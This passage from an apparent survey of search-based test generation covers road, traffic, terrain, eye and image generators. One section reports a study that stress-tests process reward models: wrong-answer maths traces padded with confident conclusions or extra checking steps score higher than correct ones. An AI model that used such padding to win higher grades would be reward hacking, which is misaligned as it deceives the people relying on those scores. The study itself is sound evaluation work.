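(xᵢ₊₁, yᵢ₊₁) = (xᵢ, yᵢ) + s(cos θᵢ₊₁, sin θᵢ₊₁)

A bend with curvature κ has radius 1/|κ|, so limiting the curvature limits how sharp the bends can be. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) reports that random curvatures are much more likely to produce a valid road than points spread uniformly over the map.

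A road with limited curvature can still cross itself or leave the map. A curvature of 0.05 per metre gives a reasonable radius of 20 metres, but a road that holds it for 126 metres completes a circle. Changing one curvature also moves all of the road after it, not just the part nearby as with DeepJanus's splines. If one curvature rises by 0.01 per metre over a 25-metre step, the rest of the road turns by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. A point 100 metres further on moves by about 25 metres, which may take it off the map.

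This helps to explain why tools that use curvatures differ so much in how many valid roads they produce. Only about half the roads from Frenetic, an entrant in the 2021 competition, were valid, and WOGAN did little better in 2023. CRAG, which systematically combines lengths and curvatures of road sections, reached 96%. According to *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, an extension of Frenetic called FreneticV was designed to produce fewer roads that cross themselves.

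Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, found no invalid roads among 1,174 that their tool Frenilla generated, mostly because the tool filters them out. Frenilla's mutations draw curvatures between −0.7 and 0.7, but its validity test allows only −0.1 to 0.1, so about 86% of the draws start outside the limit. The tool smooths each road and then removes any that still break the limit, cross themselves or leave the map.

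Frenilla's limit also allows bends with a radius of 10 metres. By the highway formula used earlier, a flat bend that sharp is comfortable only up to about 20 km/h, but the simulated driver could go up to 70 km/h. The test may still be fair because the driver can slow down, but the bend would not meet the 14.3-metre guideline that Riccio and Tonella applied. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how sharp a turn is too sharp. Two tools can therefore both report that all their roads are valid while accepting very different roads.

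### Crashes that no driver could avoid

On an empty road, a tester can check the geometry before the car moves. This check is not enough when there is other traffic, because vehicles that all start in sensible places can still create an unfair test.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Even if it reacts instantly, it needs 13.9²/(2 × 8), or about 12 metres, to stop. A picture of the scene looks plausible whether a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead or 30. But at 10 metres braking alone cannot prevent a collision, however good the software is, while at 30 metres a collision would be a serious fault.

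A search for collisions will tend to find unfair crashes, because they are the easiest to produce. This is the same problem as a 5 that turns into a 9. To detect an unfair crash, the generator has to check what each vehicle did and when.

### Dynasto's rule for a valid failure

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote such a rule for two cars on a two-lane highway. One car is the system under test and the other is an adversary that tries to cause a crash. The rule draws on ISO 34502, a standard that defines 24 critical highway scenarios. It is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. A crash is invalid if any of these things happened at some point before it:

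- the adversary cut in front of the tested car at less than a safe distance
- the adversary braked in front of the tested car at less than a safe distance
- the adversary accelerated while behind the tested car in the same lane

All other crashes count as valid, including those where the tested car changes lanes into the adversary. The safe distance for cars in the same lane is

d = ½(v₁²/a₁ − v₂²/a₂) + v₂τ + 5

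where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the car in front and the car behind, a₁ and a₂ are their maximum decelerations (both −5 metres per second squared), and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, the first term is zero and d = 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 10 metres. If the car in front is doing only 20 metres per second, d rises to 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres.

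These distances are short by human standards. At 90 km/h, ten metres is a gap of 0.4 seconds, while driving instructors commonly teach two seconds. The rule therefore identifies crashes that a quick automated driver could have avoided, but it does not show that the adversary drove normally. It can also reject crashes that the tested car caused. If the adversary accelerates behind the tested car and overtakes it, and the tested car later swerves into the adversary, the rule still treats the crash as invalid because of the earlier acceleration.

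### Searching behaviour, then starting conditions

Dynasto searches in two steps. First, it trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each moment the adversary can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. It receives a small reward for each step it spends closer than the safe distance, and 30 points for a valid crash. An invalid crash brings a penalty of one fifth of the shortfall in distance. For example, if the adversary causes a crash by cutting in at 12.5 metres when the safe distance is 32.5 metres, it loses 4 points.

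Dynasto records what the adversary did before each valid crash. In the second step, an evolutionary search replays these actions from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The tested car still reacts, but the adversary follows a fixed script, so the same actions could become unfair from a new starting position. Dynasto therefore applies the validity rule again after every run.

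Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers, giving every method 4,000 runs. Dynasto used 3,000 for training and 1,000 for the second step. They report that it found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, although the gain for one controller is about 78% in their detailed results. For the other controller, Dynasto found 11.4% more than a version that searched behaviour and starting conditions at the same time.

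Another comparison tests the reward. An earlier learned adversary, which earned the same reward for every crash, found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search over fixed sequences of actions. An adversary trained with Dynasto's reward found more than either. Learning to react to the tested car was therefore not enough to outperform the evolutionary search, probably because many of the crashes the earlier adversary produced were ones that the rule discards.

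Dynasto sorts the failures by converting each into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouping similar sequences. About 200 distinct failures per controller formed about 12 groups. In some groups, the tested car did not brake when the adversary slowed down, and in others it moved into a lane the adversary already occupied. Humeniuk and colleagues watched examples and judged the failures valid.

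They had also checked the rule against 50 hand-labelled scenes. This is useful evidence for two cars in a simple two-dimensional simulator, but the controllers were only briefly trained and made basic mistakes. A busy street would need many more rules, since the adversary might be a cyclist or be avoiding a third car.

### Asking drivers whether traffic looks real

*From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests driving software in such traffic. Its generator, PtoP, places 20 cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the tested car in the simulator CARLA. A neural network predicts how dangerous each starting position is. PtoP moves some of the road users towards more dangerous positions while pushing them away from one another, so they do not all end up in the same place. A separate tool then controls their movements during the drive.

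PtoP keeps starting positions within set limits and at least a lane's width apart. Liang and colleagues consider the resulting scenes physically plausible, but these constraints do not control movement after the start. They therefore asked 30 experienced drivers to watch 12 randomly chosen videos and rate how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved, from 1 (very unrealistic) to 5 (very realistic).

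The median rating was above the neutral 3 for every video, and the mean fell below 3 for only one. Agreement among the drivers was substantial, at 0.714 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One driver doubted that two surrounding cars would collide in reality after changing lanes at the same time. Another complained that vehicles "were constantly changing lanes". Ratings above neutral are a fairly low bar, and it is hard to know what a good score would be without videos of real traffic or another generator's scenes for comparison.

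The question also left out whether the tested car could have avoided the violation. In one case Liang and colleagues describe, a cyclist suddenly moves into the car's lane, and the car brakes sharply but still hits the cyclist. A driver could reasonably call this realistic, since cyclists sometimes swerve. Under a rule like Dynasto's, the case might be invalid because the cyclist left too little room. PtoP counts any collision between the tested car and another vehicle as a violation.

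In PtoP's main result, 23.1% of its tests on the driving system Apollo in a compact town ended in a violation, compared with 18.1% for the weakest of three rival tools and 21.0% for the strongest. Liang and colleagues highlight the improvement of nearly 28% over the weakest tool, but the improvement over the strongest is about 10%. Neither comparison shows how many of the additional violations a better driver would have avoided.

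### Terrain for robots with legs

Tests for robots that walk over rough ground raise the same question of whether a test is solvable. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) built terrain from eight smooth bumps or hollows. Eight numbers set the position, widths, steepness, rotation and height of each, so 64 numbers describe the whole terrain.

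They searched these numbers with a newer algorithm related to MAP-Elites, using a map with six axes that describe how the robot fails. Five axes measure the share of the robot's total penalty that comes from each of five problems: turning wrongly, moving wrongly forwards, moving wrongly sideways, hitting the ground too hard, and stumbling. The sixth records whether the robot's pelvis hits the ground. Each cell keeps the terrain that causes the most trouble of that kind.

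A tiny change in the robot's starting position can completely change how it falls. The search therefore runs the robot 20 times on each terrain and scores it by

average penalty − spread of the penalties − 2 × share of runs without a collision

where the last term applies only if at least one run has a collision. The score favours terrains on which the robot fails in the same way every time. A simulated drive could benefit from the same approach, since the same road can produce different drives.

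The search produced 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie and 1,129 for the four-legged ANYmal. On one of them, Cassie veered to one side on a narrow platform, which happened only when the platform was a particular width. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues point out that tests on hand-made terrain might have missed this.

They then trained the robots further on the generated terrains. On generated terrains held back for testing, Cassie avoided hitting its pelvis in 95.7% of runs, compared with 74.3% after the same amount of extra training on hand-made terrain alone. ANYmal avoided body collisions in 91.4% of runs, compared with 59.8%. A robot stuck in front of an obstacle also avoids a collision, so these figures do not show that the terrains are passable. A single example gives stronger evidence: the retrained ANYmal climbed over an obstacle that had previously blocked it.

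Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee passable or realistic terrain. The input model limits each bump to a height of 0.25, presumably in metres, but the heights of overlapping bumps add up, so eight bumps in the same place could make a platform 2 metres high.

### Encoding, checking or rewarding validity

Building a rule into the encoding takes the least computation during the search, because no candidate can break the rule. This works well for limits on single numbers, such as speed or curvature, and for simple links between numbers, such as fog and visibility. It works less well for properties of the whole input. For example, the terrain model limits each bump but not their sum, and a curvature model limits each bend but doesn't stop several bends from forming a loop. An encoding can also restrict the search too much, for example when mutation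 can't change the road shape.

Checking candidates after generation can enforce any rule that a program can calculate, but the generator then needs 1/p attempts on average for each valid candidate, where p is the share that pass. At WOGAN's pass rate of 54%, that is 1.85 attempts, which hardly matters because its geometric check runs before the simulation. Dynasto can check whether a crash was avoidable only after the simulation, so every rejected crash uses up one of its 4,000 runs.

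Putting validity in the search objective reduces this waste by steering the search towards valid candidates. It makes most sense for rules that need a full simulation to check. However, the search can accept a penalty if other rewards outweigh it. In Dynasto, an adversary that stays at half the safe distance for all 40 steps of a run earns about 20 points without causing a crash, two thirds of the bonus for a valid crash. The reward therefore cannot replace the validity check, and Dynasto uses both.

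## Feature maps for testing models that grade reasoning

Dynasto has to simulate a whole drive before it can tell whether a crash was avoidable. A maths problem with a known numerical answer is much faster to check, because a program only has to compare two numbers. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) use such problems to test models that grade reasoning. They search with MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind DeepHyperion.

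A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Developers use these scores to train a language model and to guide it while it writes an answer (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Under Attack*). If the scores reward a feature that tends to accompany correct reasoning, such as a confident tone, training can strengthen that feature without improving the reasoning.

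### Editing a correct solution

The structured description of each test input consists of a base trace, a kind of edit and a size from one to five. A program produces the altered text from this description, much as a renderer draws a digit from its curves. The base traces are correct solutions to school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

All five kinds of edit leave the trace with a wrong final answer. One kind only replaces the final number with a nearby one. The other four also add a confident conclusion, extra checking steps, formal mathematical language, or repetitions of the wrong answer. The edit's size determines how much text it adds or how far it moves the number.

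The search looks for edited traces that score higher than the original. If S is the score of a whole trace, from 0 to 1, the gain of an edit is

gain = max(0, S(edited trace) − S(original trace))

provided that the original answer is right and the edited one is wrong. Otherwise the gain is zero. If a correct trace scores 0.70 and its edited version scores 0.78, the gain is 0.08 and the test counts as a failure of the reward model.

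### Verifying the answer

Before a test counts as valid, a program reads the final answer in the original trace and checks that it exactly matches the one in the dataset. It then reads the edited trace's answer the same way and checks that it is wrong. Edits that leave no readable answer are discarded. Of 120 sampled traces, 107 passed the first check, and only these entered the main search.

The digit generators assume that a mutated 5 is still a 5, so they can record a failure when the mutation produces a 6 and the classifier reads it correctly. Here the edit changes the correct verdict on purpose and the program confirms the change, which avoids this problem.

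The answer check resembles the rule that a road must not cross itself. Both are exact, take very little computation, and cover a single property. A road that passes the crossing rule can still have an impossibly sharp bend, and a trace with a verified wrong answer can still contain added sentences that make no sense. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge this and recommend that people check a sample for fluency and plausibility. A grader should still score a correct solution above a garbled trace with a wrong answer, so failing to do so is more meaningful than misreading a scribble. But the failure may reveal little about how the grader handles traces that a real model would write.

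An earlier study, *EST-PRM*, shows how much an answer check can miss. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered traces in ways meant to keep both the answer and the reasoning intact. Three annotators then examined 500 of the altered traces.

| Alteration | Answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Adding redundant steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordering steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Adding confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

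Reordering made the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of traces but changed the answer in only 5.9%. A program that compared only the answers would therefore have accepted at least 5.4% of the reordered traces despite their invalid reasoning.

### The strongest failure in each cell

The five kinds of edit and five sizes form a map of 25 cells. For each base trace, the search starts with one edit of each kind and then makes 40 mutations, each of which switches the kind or moves the size up or down one level. As in DeepHyperion, the search keeps the strongest failure in each cell, here the edit with the largest gain on any of the problems.

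Shihab and Afrin mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They combined its step scores in two ways, using the mean and the lowest score. They also tested a model from the RLHFlow project and repeated the Qwen test on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The last two columns of the table refer to the mean.

| Model and problems | Traces | Failures with mean | Failures with minimum | Cells with a failure | Largest gain |
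|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 107 | 44 | 1 | 10 of 25 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 82 | 41 | 19 | 8 of 25 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 107 | 645 | 675 | 25 of 25 | 0.005 |

The test counts any increase as a failure, however small. The RLHFlow model has failures in every cell, but its largest gain is 0.005, which would rarely affect a choice between two answers. With the mean, the Qwen model failed on 18 of the 107 GSM8K problems, but only four had a gain above 0.1.

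Shihab and Afrin excluded a fourth result, from a Skywork model, because the program that read the scores could not parse the model's output and returned zero every time. On a map, these zeros would have looked like perfect robustness.

### Why the mean fails

Most of the strongest Qwen failures came from extra checking steps, and simple arithmetic explains them. If a trace has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the mean by

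m/(k + m) × (u − r)

so the mean rises whenever the added steps score better than the existing ones.

Suppose the four steps of a correct trace score 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.8. Changing the final answer lowers the last score to 0.4 and the mean to 0.7. Adding four harmless-looking steps that score 0.95 each then raises the mean to 0.825, above the correct trace's 0.8. The minimum score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and stays there, because adding steps cannot raise it. Rewriting the lowest-scoring step still could.

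A control experiment supports this explanation. Shihab and Afrin replaced the persuasive edits with five mechanical ones that also changed the final number. The search found 47 failures, all from the two edits that added neutral text; the other three only corrupted the trace. The added text therefore did not need to be deceptive to cause failures.

The failures with the mean also depend on using the Qwen model in an unusual way. Tiwari and colleagues score its traces by the minimum because its developers trained it to find the first error. For a developer who does the same, the failures with the minimum are more relevant. There was one on GSM8K and 19 on MATH-500, and none of the MATH-500 failures had a gain above 0.020.

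### Simpler searches and retraining

MAP-Elites was unnecessary for a map this small. With the same 45 evaluations per problem, random edits and a systematic run through all the cells each found failures in 12 cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 10 and a search for only the largest gain found them in 3.

Good starting points matter much more on DeepHyperion's digit map than on this one because the axes differ. Here, a cell's coordinates are the generator's own settings, so it can fill a cell by choosing that cell's kind and size of edit. DeepHyperion's coordinates are measurements of the finished image, and the generator cannot set these directly. To get a thin digit that leans left, it has to mutate curves until one appears.

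The map was also no better as a source of training data. Shihab and Afrin retrained the Qwen model on failures from 53 problems, then ran a new search on 54 others. The number of problems with a failure fell from eight to between two and four, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Retraining on failures from random edits, or on the strongest failures alone, worked at least as well as retraining on failures from the map. The map's advantage is that it records which kinds of edit the search has tried and how badly the model failed on each.

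### What coverage can certify

A nearly full map does not guarantee that the remaining failures are minor. Shihab and Afrin prove that even if developers have found and repaired the failures in 96% of cells, the worst remaining failure can be more than 4% as bad as the worst one before the repairs.

Let ρ be the share of cells that developers have repaired, ε an upper limit on the gain in those cells, and U the largest gain in the others, including any increase caused by the retraining. Then

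average of the cells' largest gains ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

largest gain anywhere ≤ max(ε, U)

Suppose developers have repaired 24 of the 25 cells, with ε = 0.02, and the last cell still allows a gain of 0.294. The average gain is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.294, or about 0.031, but the worst case is still 0.294. Coverage limits the average gain and the number of bad cells, but an unrepaired cell can still allow as large a gain as any cell did before the repairs.

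An artificial map with 576 cells and known gains shows the same effect. Shihab and Afrin scaled the gains so that the largest was 1. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the largest remaining gain at 0.954, and at 96% coverage it was still 0.616.

Even ε is hard to establish, because the worst edit a search tries may not be the worst possible. The main search of the Qwen model found a largest gain of 0.294 over 107 problems. A separate search of the unrepaired model found a larger gain, 0.333, on only about half as many problems.

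A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between tests. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest one that developers have checked, and L the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. If every checked test has a gain of at most ε, then

largest gain anywhere ≤ ε + L × r

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, the steepest change they observed. They set the distance between two different kinds of edit to 1, and the distance between the smallest and largest sizes of one kind also to 1. Checking the 20 worst cells leaves r = 1, because those cells omit one kind of edit, so the limit is 0.48. By the same formula, checking only the middle size of each of the five kinds gives r = 0.5 and a lower limit of 0.25.

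Checking all 25 cells gives r = 0 and a limit of 0.02 only if all texts in a cell behave alike, and they do not. When Shihab and Afrin reworded the edits, the rate of problems with a failure fell from 14.8% to 3.7% before any retraining. The distance also leaves out differences between maths problems, and the true L may be larger than 0.46. Shihab and Afrin therefore call the result a diagnostic and not a certificate. A full map covers the 25 combinations of edit and size for the wordings and problems tested, but not everything a language model could write.

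### The same limit for digits and roads

The argument does not depend on text, so it also applies to DeepHyperion's maps. Many of their digit cells also mix images that the classifier misclassifies with images that it classifies correctly, so the stored image cannot represent the rest. An empty cell is not evidence of safety, since DeepAtash later found failures in digit cells that the illumination search had left empty.

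The share of filled cells is even harder to interpret on these maps because Zohdinasab and colleagues let each map grow as the search finds new values. An input far from the others can therefore lower the share even though the search has covered more.

A map also leaves out whatever its axes do not measure. The map of boldness and rotation puts a broken 5 and an unbroken one in the same cell if they have the same number of light pixels and the same tilt. The published digit maps started only from 5s. The feature maps for roads cannot cover rain or darkness, because the input model allows only clear daylight.

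Distance offers little help. DLFuzz can change a classifier's answer with very faint noise, so L must be very large when distance is measured in pixels, and a useful limit would require checking images that are extremely close together. For roads, Chen and colleagues found that the simulator can produce different drives on the same road, so even a checked road has no fixed result.

One advantage of DeepHyperion's maps over the reasoning map is that a developer can place any digit on them, including one from another generator or a real user, because their axes measure the finished input. The axes of the reasoning map's 5 by 5 grid are the kind and size of an edit, so a developer can't place a faulty solution on it if a language model wrote that solution unaided.

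### Composing prompts from features

A fixed list of features can also describe a request to a chatbot. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants that recommend places to visit. It mutates this description and has a language model write the request from it, whereas XMutant mutated the words of a finished film review.

The description has 13 features. Some specify content, such as the type of place, cuisine and minimum rating. Others set the style, such as politeness or slang, or add disturbances such as missing words and "hm". Together they allow 11,664,000 combinations. Rules remove those that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a hospital. The language model GPT-4o mini turned "bar", "Italian", "rating 4" and "polite" into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

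Two experts who had not helped to develop STELLAR reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5% valid on average. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 98%. The share of valid requests may be lower among those that caused failures, because the experts reviewed requests generated before the search. In one navigation test, about 24% of requests led to a failure. If 6.5% of requests were invalid and all of them counted as failures, they would make up about 27% of the failures.

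Label preservation is a problem here too. A program judges the assistant partly by comparing its recommendation with the features in the description. If the written request leaves out the minimum rating, the assistant can lose points for missing a requirement it was never given. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that the written requests may not match their features exactly.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) extended the method to assistants that control windows, lights and heating. They reported that 96% of the requests to these assistants were valid. They added an archive that rewards new kinds of failure and adapted DeepJanus's repopulation step. To compare variety, they grouped similar failures and counted the groups each method reached.

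On the openly available navigation assistant, the best version reached 86% of the groups and found an average of 91 failures per run, while the original search reached 75% and found 136. Across all five assistants and chatbots tested, the best version reached 78% of the groups on average, the same as random sampling, though it usually found more failures. These percentages have the same limitation as a feature map, because the groups include only failures that at least one of the compared methods found.

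## The cost of building an input model

People had to build an input model for each of these generators before it could produce a test. Riccio and Tonella call the need for a good input model the main limitation of the approach, and Zohdinasab lists writing such models among the obstacles to wider use of illumination search. No published study appears to report how many person-hours it takes to build one. The nearest figure is for labelling features, which took Zohdinasab's assessors at most about 19 hours for digits and roads together. The papers do describe the parts of each model and which of them already existed.

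### What a team has to find or write

To test a network on a new kind of input, a team first needs a numerical description of the input that a search can change, and a renderer that turns the description into an input. It also needs a set of constraints, a mutation operator with a suitable range, and starting examples, which it can get by converting real inputs or sampling new ones. The distance measure and the fitness function are part of the search, but they depend on the kind of input, so a new domain usually needs new ones.

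| Part | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reused: Bézier curves in the SVG format | Written: ten control points, joined by a known type of spline |
| Starting examples | Reused: MNIST images, traced by Potrace | Written: random points 25 metres apart |
| Renderer | Reused: LibRsvg and Cairo | Reused: the BeamNG simulator |
| Mutation | Written: move one point by 0.01 to 0.6 | Written: move one point by 1 to 6 |
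| Constraints | Written: points stay on the grid | Written: the road fits on the map and does not cross itself |
| Distance | Reused: Euclidean distance between pixels | Adapted: weighted Levenshtein distance |
| Fitness | Written: margin between confidence scores | Written: distance from the edge of the lane |

The reused parts would have taken by far the most work to build. Few testing teams could write a driving simulator like BeamNG for one experiment. The parts that Riccio and Tonella wrote are mostly short formulas and checks, but they still have a large effect on validity, as the missing limit on sharp bends showed. Finding such gaps took surveys and comparisons with outside standards. A realistic estimate of the work needed for an input model would include that checking as well as the programming.

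Later projects can also reuse a finished model, but only for inputs that it describes well. Weißl and colleagues ran DeepJanus's curve model on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. People recognised some kind of clothing in 82% of their judgements of the resulting images, but the intended kind in only 27%. For handwritten digits in the same study, the figures were 83% and 69%. These percentages are rough because the study used only ten images for each tool on each collection, with about 20 judges. Reusing the model saved nearly all the work of building one, but left most of the clothing tests with unreliable labels.

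### Time per test

A team builds the model once, but every test takes time to run. Weißl and colleagues measured an average of 3.9 seconds per 15,000 iterations for DeepJanus on digits, or about 0.26 milliseconds each. At that rate, a tester could try nearly 14 million digits in an hour, compared with 60 roads if each requires a one-minute simulated drive.

Running time also rises when the description fits the inputs poorly. On house numbers, the same 15,000 iterations took DeepJanus 105 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 258 seconds. Weißl and colleagues explain that the mutations need certain patterns in the traced curves, and that when those patterns are missing, the tool wastes time on mutations that have no effect.

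These differences affect how much work is worth putting into an input model. A wasted digit test takes almost no time, so crude mutations and a few simple checks are enough to start a search. When each test takes a minute or more, it makes sense to do extra work building parts that avoid drives, such as DeepAtash-LR's formulas for predicting how a drive will go.

### Rendered eyes

A simulator already contains much of an input model, because it turns a list of parameters into an image. In *DEEPMETIS*, Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) used UnityEyes, a free program that renders the area around a human eye, to test a network that estimates where the eye is looking from an eye image and the angle of the head.

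UnityEyes describes each image by the angles of the head and eye, the sizes of the pupil and iris, the textures of the iris and skin, and several lighting settings. The user can set only the head and eye angles directly. UnityEyes sets the rest automatically and saves all the values in a file alongside the image.

Riccio and colleagues therefore had to learn the valid range of each hidden parameter by rendering more than a million images and analysing the files. To mutate an eye, their tool, DeepMetis, changes the value of one parameter. It then uses UnityEyes to generate about 200 images with the desired head and eye angles, and keeps the one whose other parameters are closest to the desired values.

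The tool measures how different two eyes are by comparing three kinds of parameter. For plain numbers that differ by d, it uses d/(d + 1), so a difference of 0.25 in pupil size counts as 0.2. For directions, it uses the angle between them in radians. For categories such as skin texture, it uses 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The overall difference is a weighted sum of these values.

The correct answer for every rendered eye is known, because the direction of gaze is one of the parameters. If a mutation turns the eye by three degrees, the expected answer changes by the same amount. The tool accepts errors of up to 5 degrees and measures closeness to failure as 5 minus the error in degrees, so a negative value is a failure.

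### What DeepMetis found with eyes and digits

DeepMetis uses these inputs to judge the quality of a test set. A good test set should reveal faults in training, so Riccio and colleagues deliberately trained faulty versions of each network. For one digit classifier, they removed about 90% of the training data. They trained each version 20 times, because accuracy varies between training runs, and counted a fault as detected if the test results differed clearly from those of the sound networks. DeepMetis searches for inputs that a sound network handles correctly and the faulty versions get wrong.

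The table shows the average detection score for 12 faulty digit classifiers and 10 faulty gaze networks. Faults that vary in degree, such as missing data, can receive a partial score. The numbers in brackets show the average number of tests added.

| Test set | Digits | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test set alone | 2% | 29% |
| With tests from DeepJanus | 61% (8) | 33% (76) |
| With tests from DLFuzz | 85% (91) | Not applicable |
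| With tests from DeepMetis | 89% (19) | 68% (517) |

Riccio and colleagues had to weaken the test sets first, because the original ones already scored 100% and 92.5%. The gains therefore show that DeepMetis can repair a poor test set, but not that it can improve a good one. DeepJanus was also at a disadvantage, because it worked only with the fault-free network and could not target the faults. In a further experiment, Riccio and colleagues held back each fault in turn and added only tests generated for other kinds of fault. The enlarged test sets still detected the held-back fault in 82% of cases on average.

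Testers cannot set every UnityEyes parameter, so each eye mutant takes about 200 images instead of one, which slows the search. With five copies of the faulty network, a search on digits created about 100,000 mutants in 22 minutes, or 13 milliseconds each, while a search on eyes created about 1,200 in 66 minutes, or 3.3 seconds each. The two searches ran on different computers, so the comparison is approximate. Most of the eye search's time probably went into rendering. When Riccio and colleagues raised the number of faulty copies from one to 20, the digit search slowed from 6 minutes to 57, but the eye search only from 53 to 69.

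Riccio and colleagues counted any eye that UnityEyes rendered within the valid ranges as valid, and did not ask people to judge the images. They also trained and tested the gaze network only on rendered eyes (129,285 in total). The results therefore don't show how often the same failures would occur with photographs of real eyes.

### The gap between rendered and real images

A network may fail on a rendered image only because the image looks artificial, or pass because the simulator leaves out something difficult. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) gives the example of AirSim, a driving simulator whose streets resemble American residential areas. A developer whose cars will drive in European cities learns less from failures on such streets.

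Some products have no suitable simulator. Car makers are developing networks that monitor the inside of a car, for example to detect a drowsy driver or an unattended child. Testing these networks would require convincing images of faces and bodies in car seats. Attaoui and colleagues conclude from their work with automotive and space companies that high-fidelity simulators for car interiors are lacking. Without one, a team would have to build its own renderer, whereas the digit, road and eye projects all used existing ones.

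Attaoui and colleagues built an input model for the surface of Mars. They started from Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and used AirSim to move the camera. They modelled rocks, bedrock, sand and soil, matched the colours and textures to real Mars images, varied the objects' sizes and positions, and added slopes, craters and cliffs.

DESIGNATE narrows the remaining gap between simulated and real images with a generative adversarial network. For street scenes, the input model consists of the car's position and orientation in the AirSim simulator. AirSim produces a map that labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The generative network, trained on real photographs of European streets and their label maps, turns this map into a realistic street image. The network under test must then predict the labels from that image.

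The score for cars is the overlap between the network's answer and the map:

overlap = correct car pixels / (correct car pixels + false car pixels + missed car pixels)

If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are correct, the overlap is 800/(800 + 100 + 200), or about 0.73. The search looks for scenes with a low overlap that also differ from those already found.

DESIGNATE found more varied failures than DeepJanus and several other methods, and retraining on its images raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points. But using a generative network to produce the images brings back the problem of label preservation. If the simulator's map contains a distant car and the generative network renders only a grey smear there, the score of the network under test falls even though it is right to find no car. Attaoui and colleagues recognise this risk and designed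 their fitness function to separate out images that are irrelevant for testing.

The painting step also needs real photographs with every pixel labeled, usually by hand. A team that trained its network on such photographs can reuse them, as Attaoui and colleagues did. This isn't an option for a team that turned to a simulator because it had little real data.

### Learned models as a cheaper substitute

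A generative model can replace the description, the renderer and most of the constraints, because it learns them from images. Maryam and colleagues used the same search to compare three kinds: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. Each model supplied 100 seeds. The search mutated the latent vector of every seed that the classifier labelled correctly, and two people judged each failure.

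The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation sizes. Each cell lists the number of failures, then how many of those both judges accepted as valid, and then how many of the valid ones kept their label.

| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
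| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

For handwritten digits, the small models produced three to three and a half times as many usable failures as the diffusion model. Maryam and colleagues think the diffusion model struggled partly because it was originally trained on colour images. For everyday photographs, the diffusion model produced more usable failures than the small models. On pizza images, people accepted all 73 of its failures and still saw the intended subject in 86% of them. Maryam and colleagues report that diffusion models produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as GANs on CIFAR-10, but their own counts are 37 for diffusion models and 5 for GANs, which is 32 more images, or about seven times as many.

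The autoencoder for digits took 6 minutes to train on a single graphics card, and the GAN took 9. Adapting the diffusion model to digits took nearly 7 hours. For ImageNet, the autoencoder needed 42 hours and the GAN 15 days, while adapting the diffusion model took only 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes exclude most of the computing time, because Maryam and colleagues started from an already trained Stable Diffusion model and adapted it to just two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adapting it to all of them in the same way would take at least ten days.

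Diffusion models are also slow to run. The autoencoder generates a digit in 0.27 milliseconds, while the diffusion model takes 0.96 seconds. On average, the diffusion model's search needed about 27 rounds of 25 images to find each digit failure, which takes nearly 11 minutes of image generation. The autoencoder's search needed 63 rounds, but generating those images took less than half a second. Image generation for the diffusion model's 87 digit seeds adds up to more than 15 hours, over twice the time it took to adapt the model.

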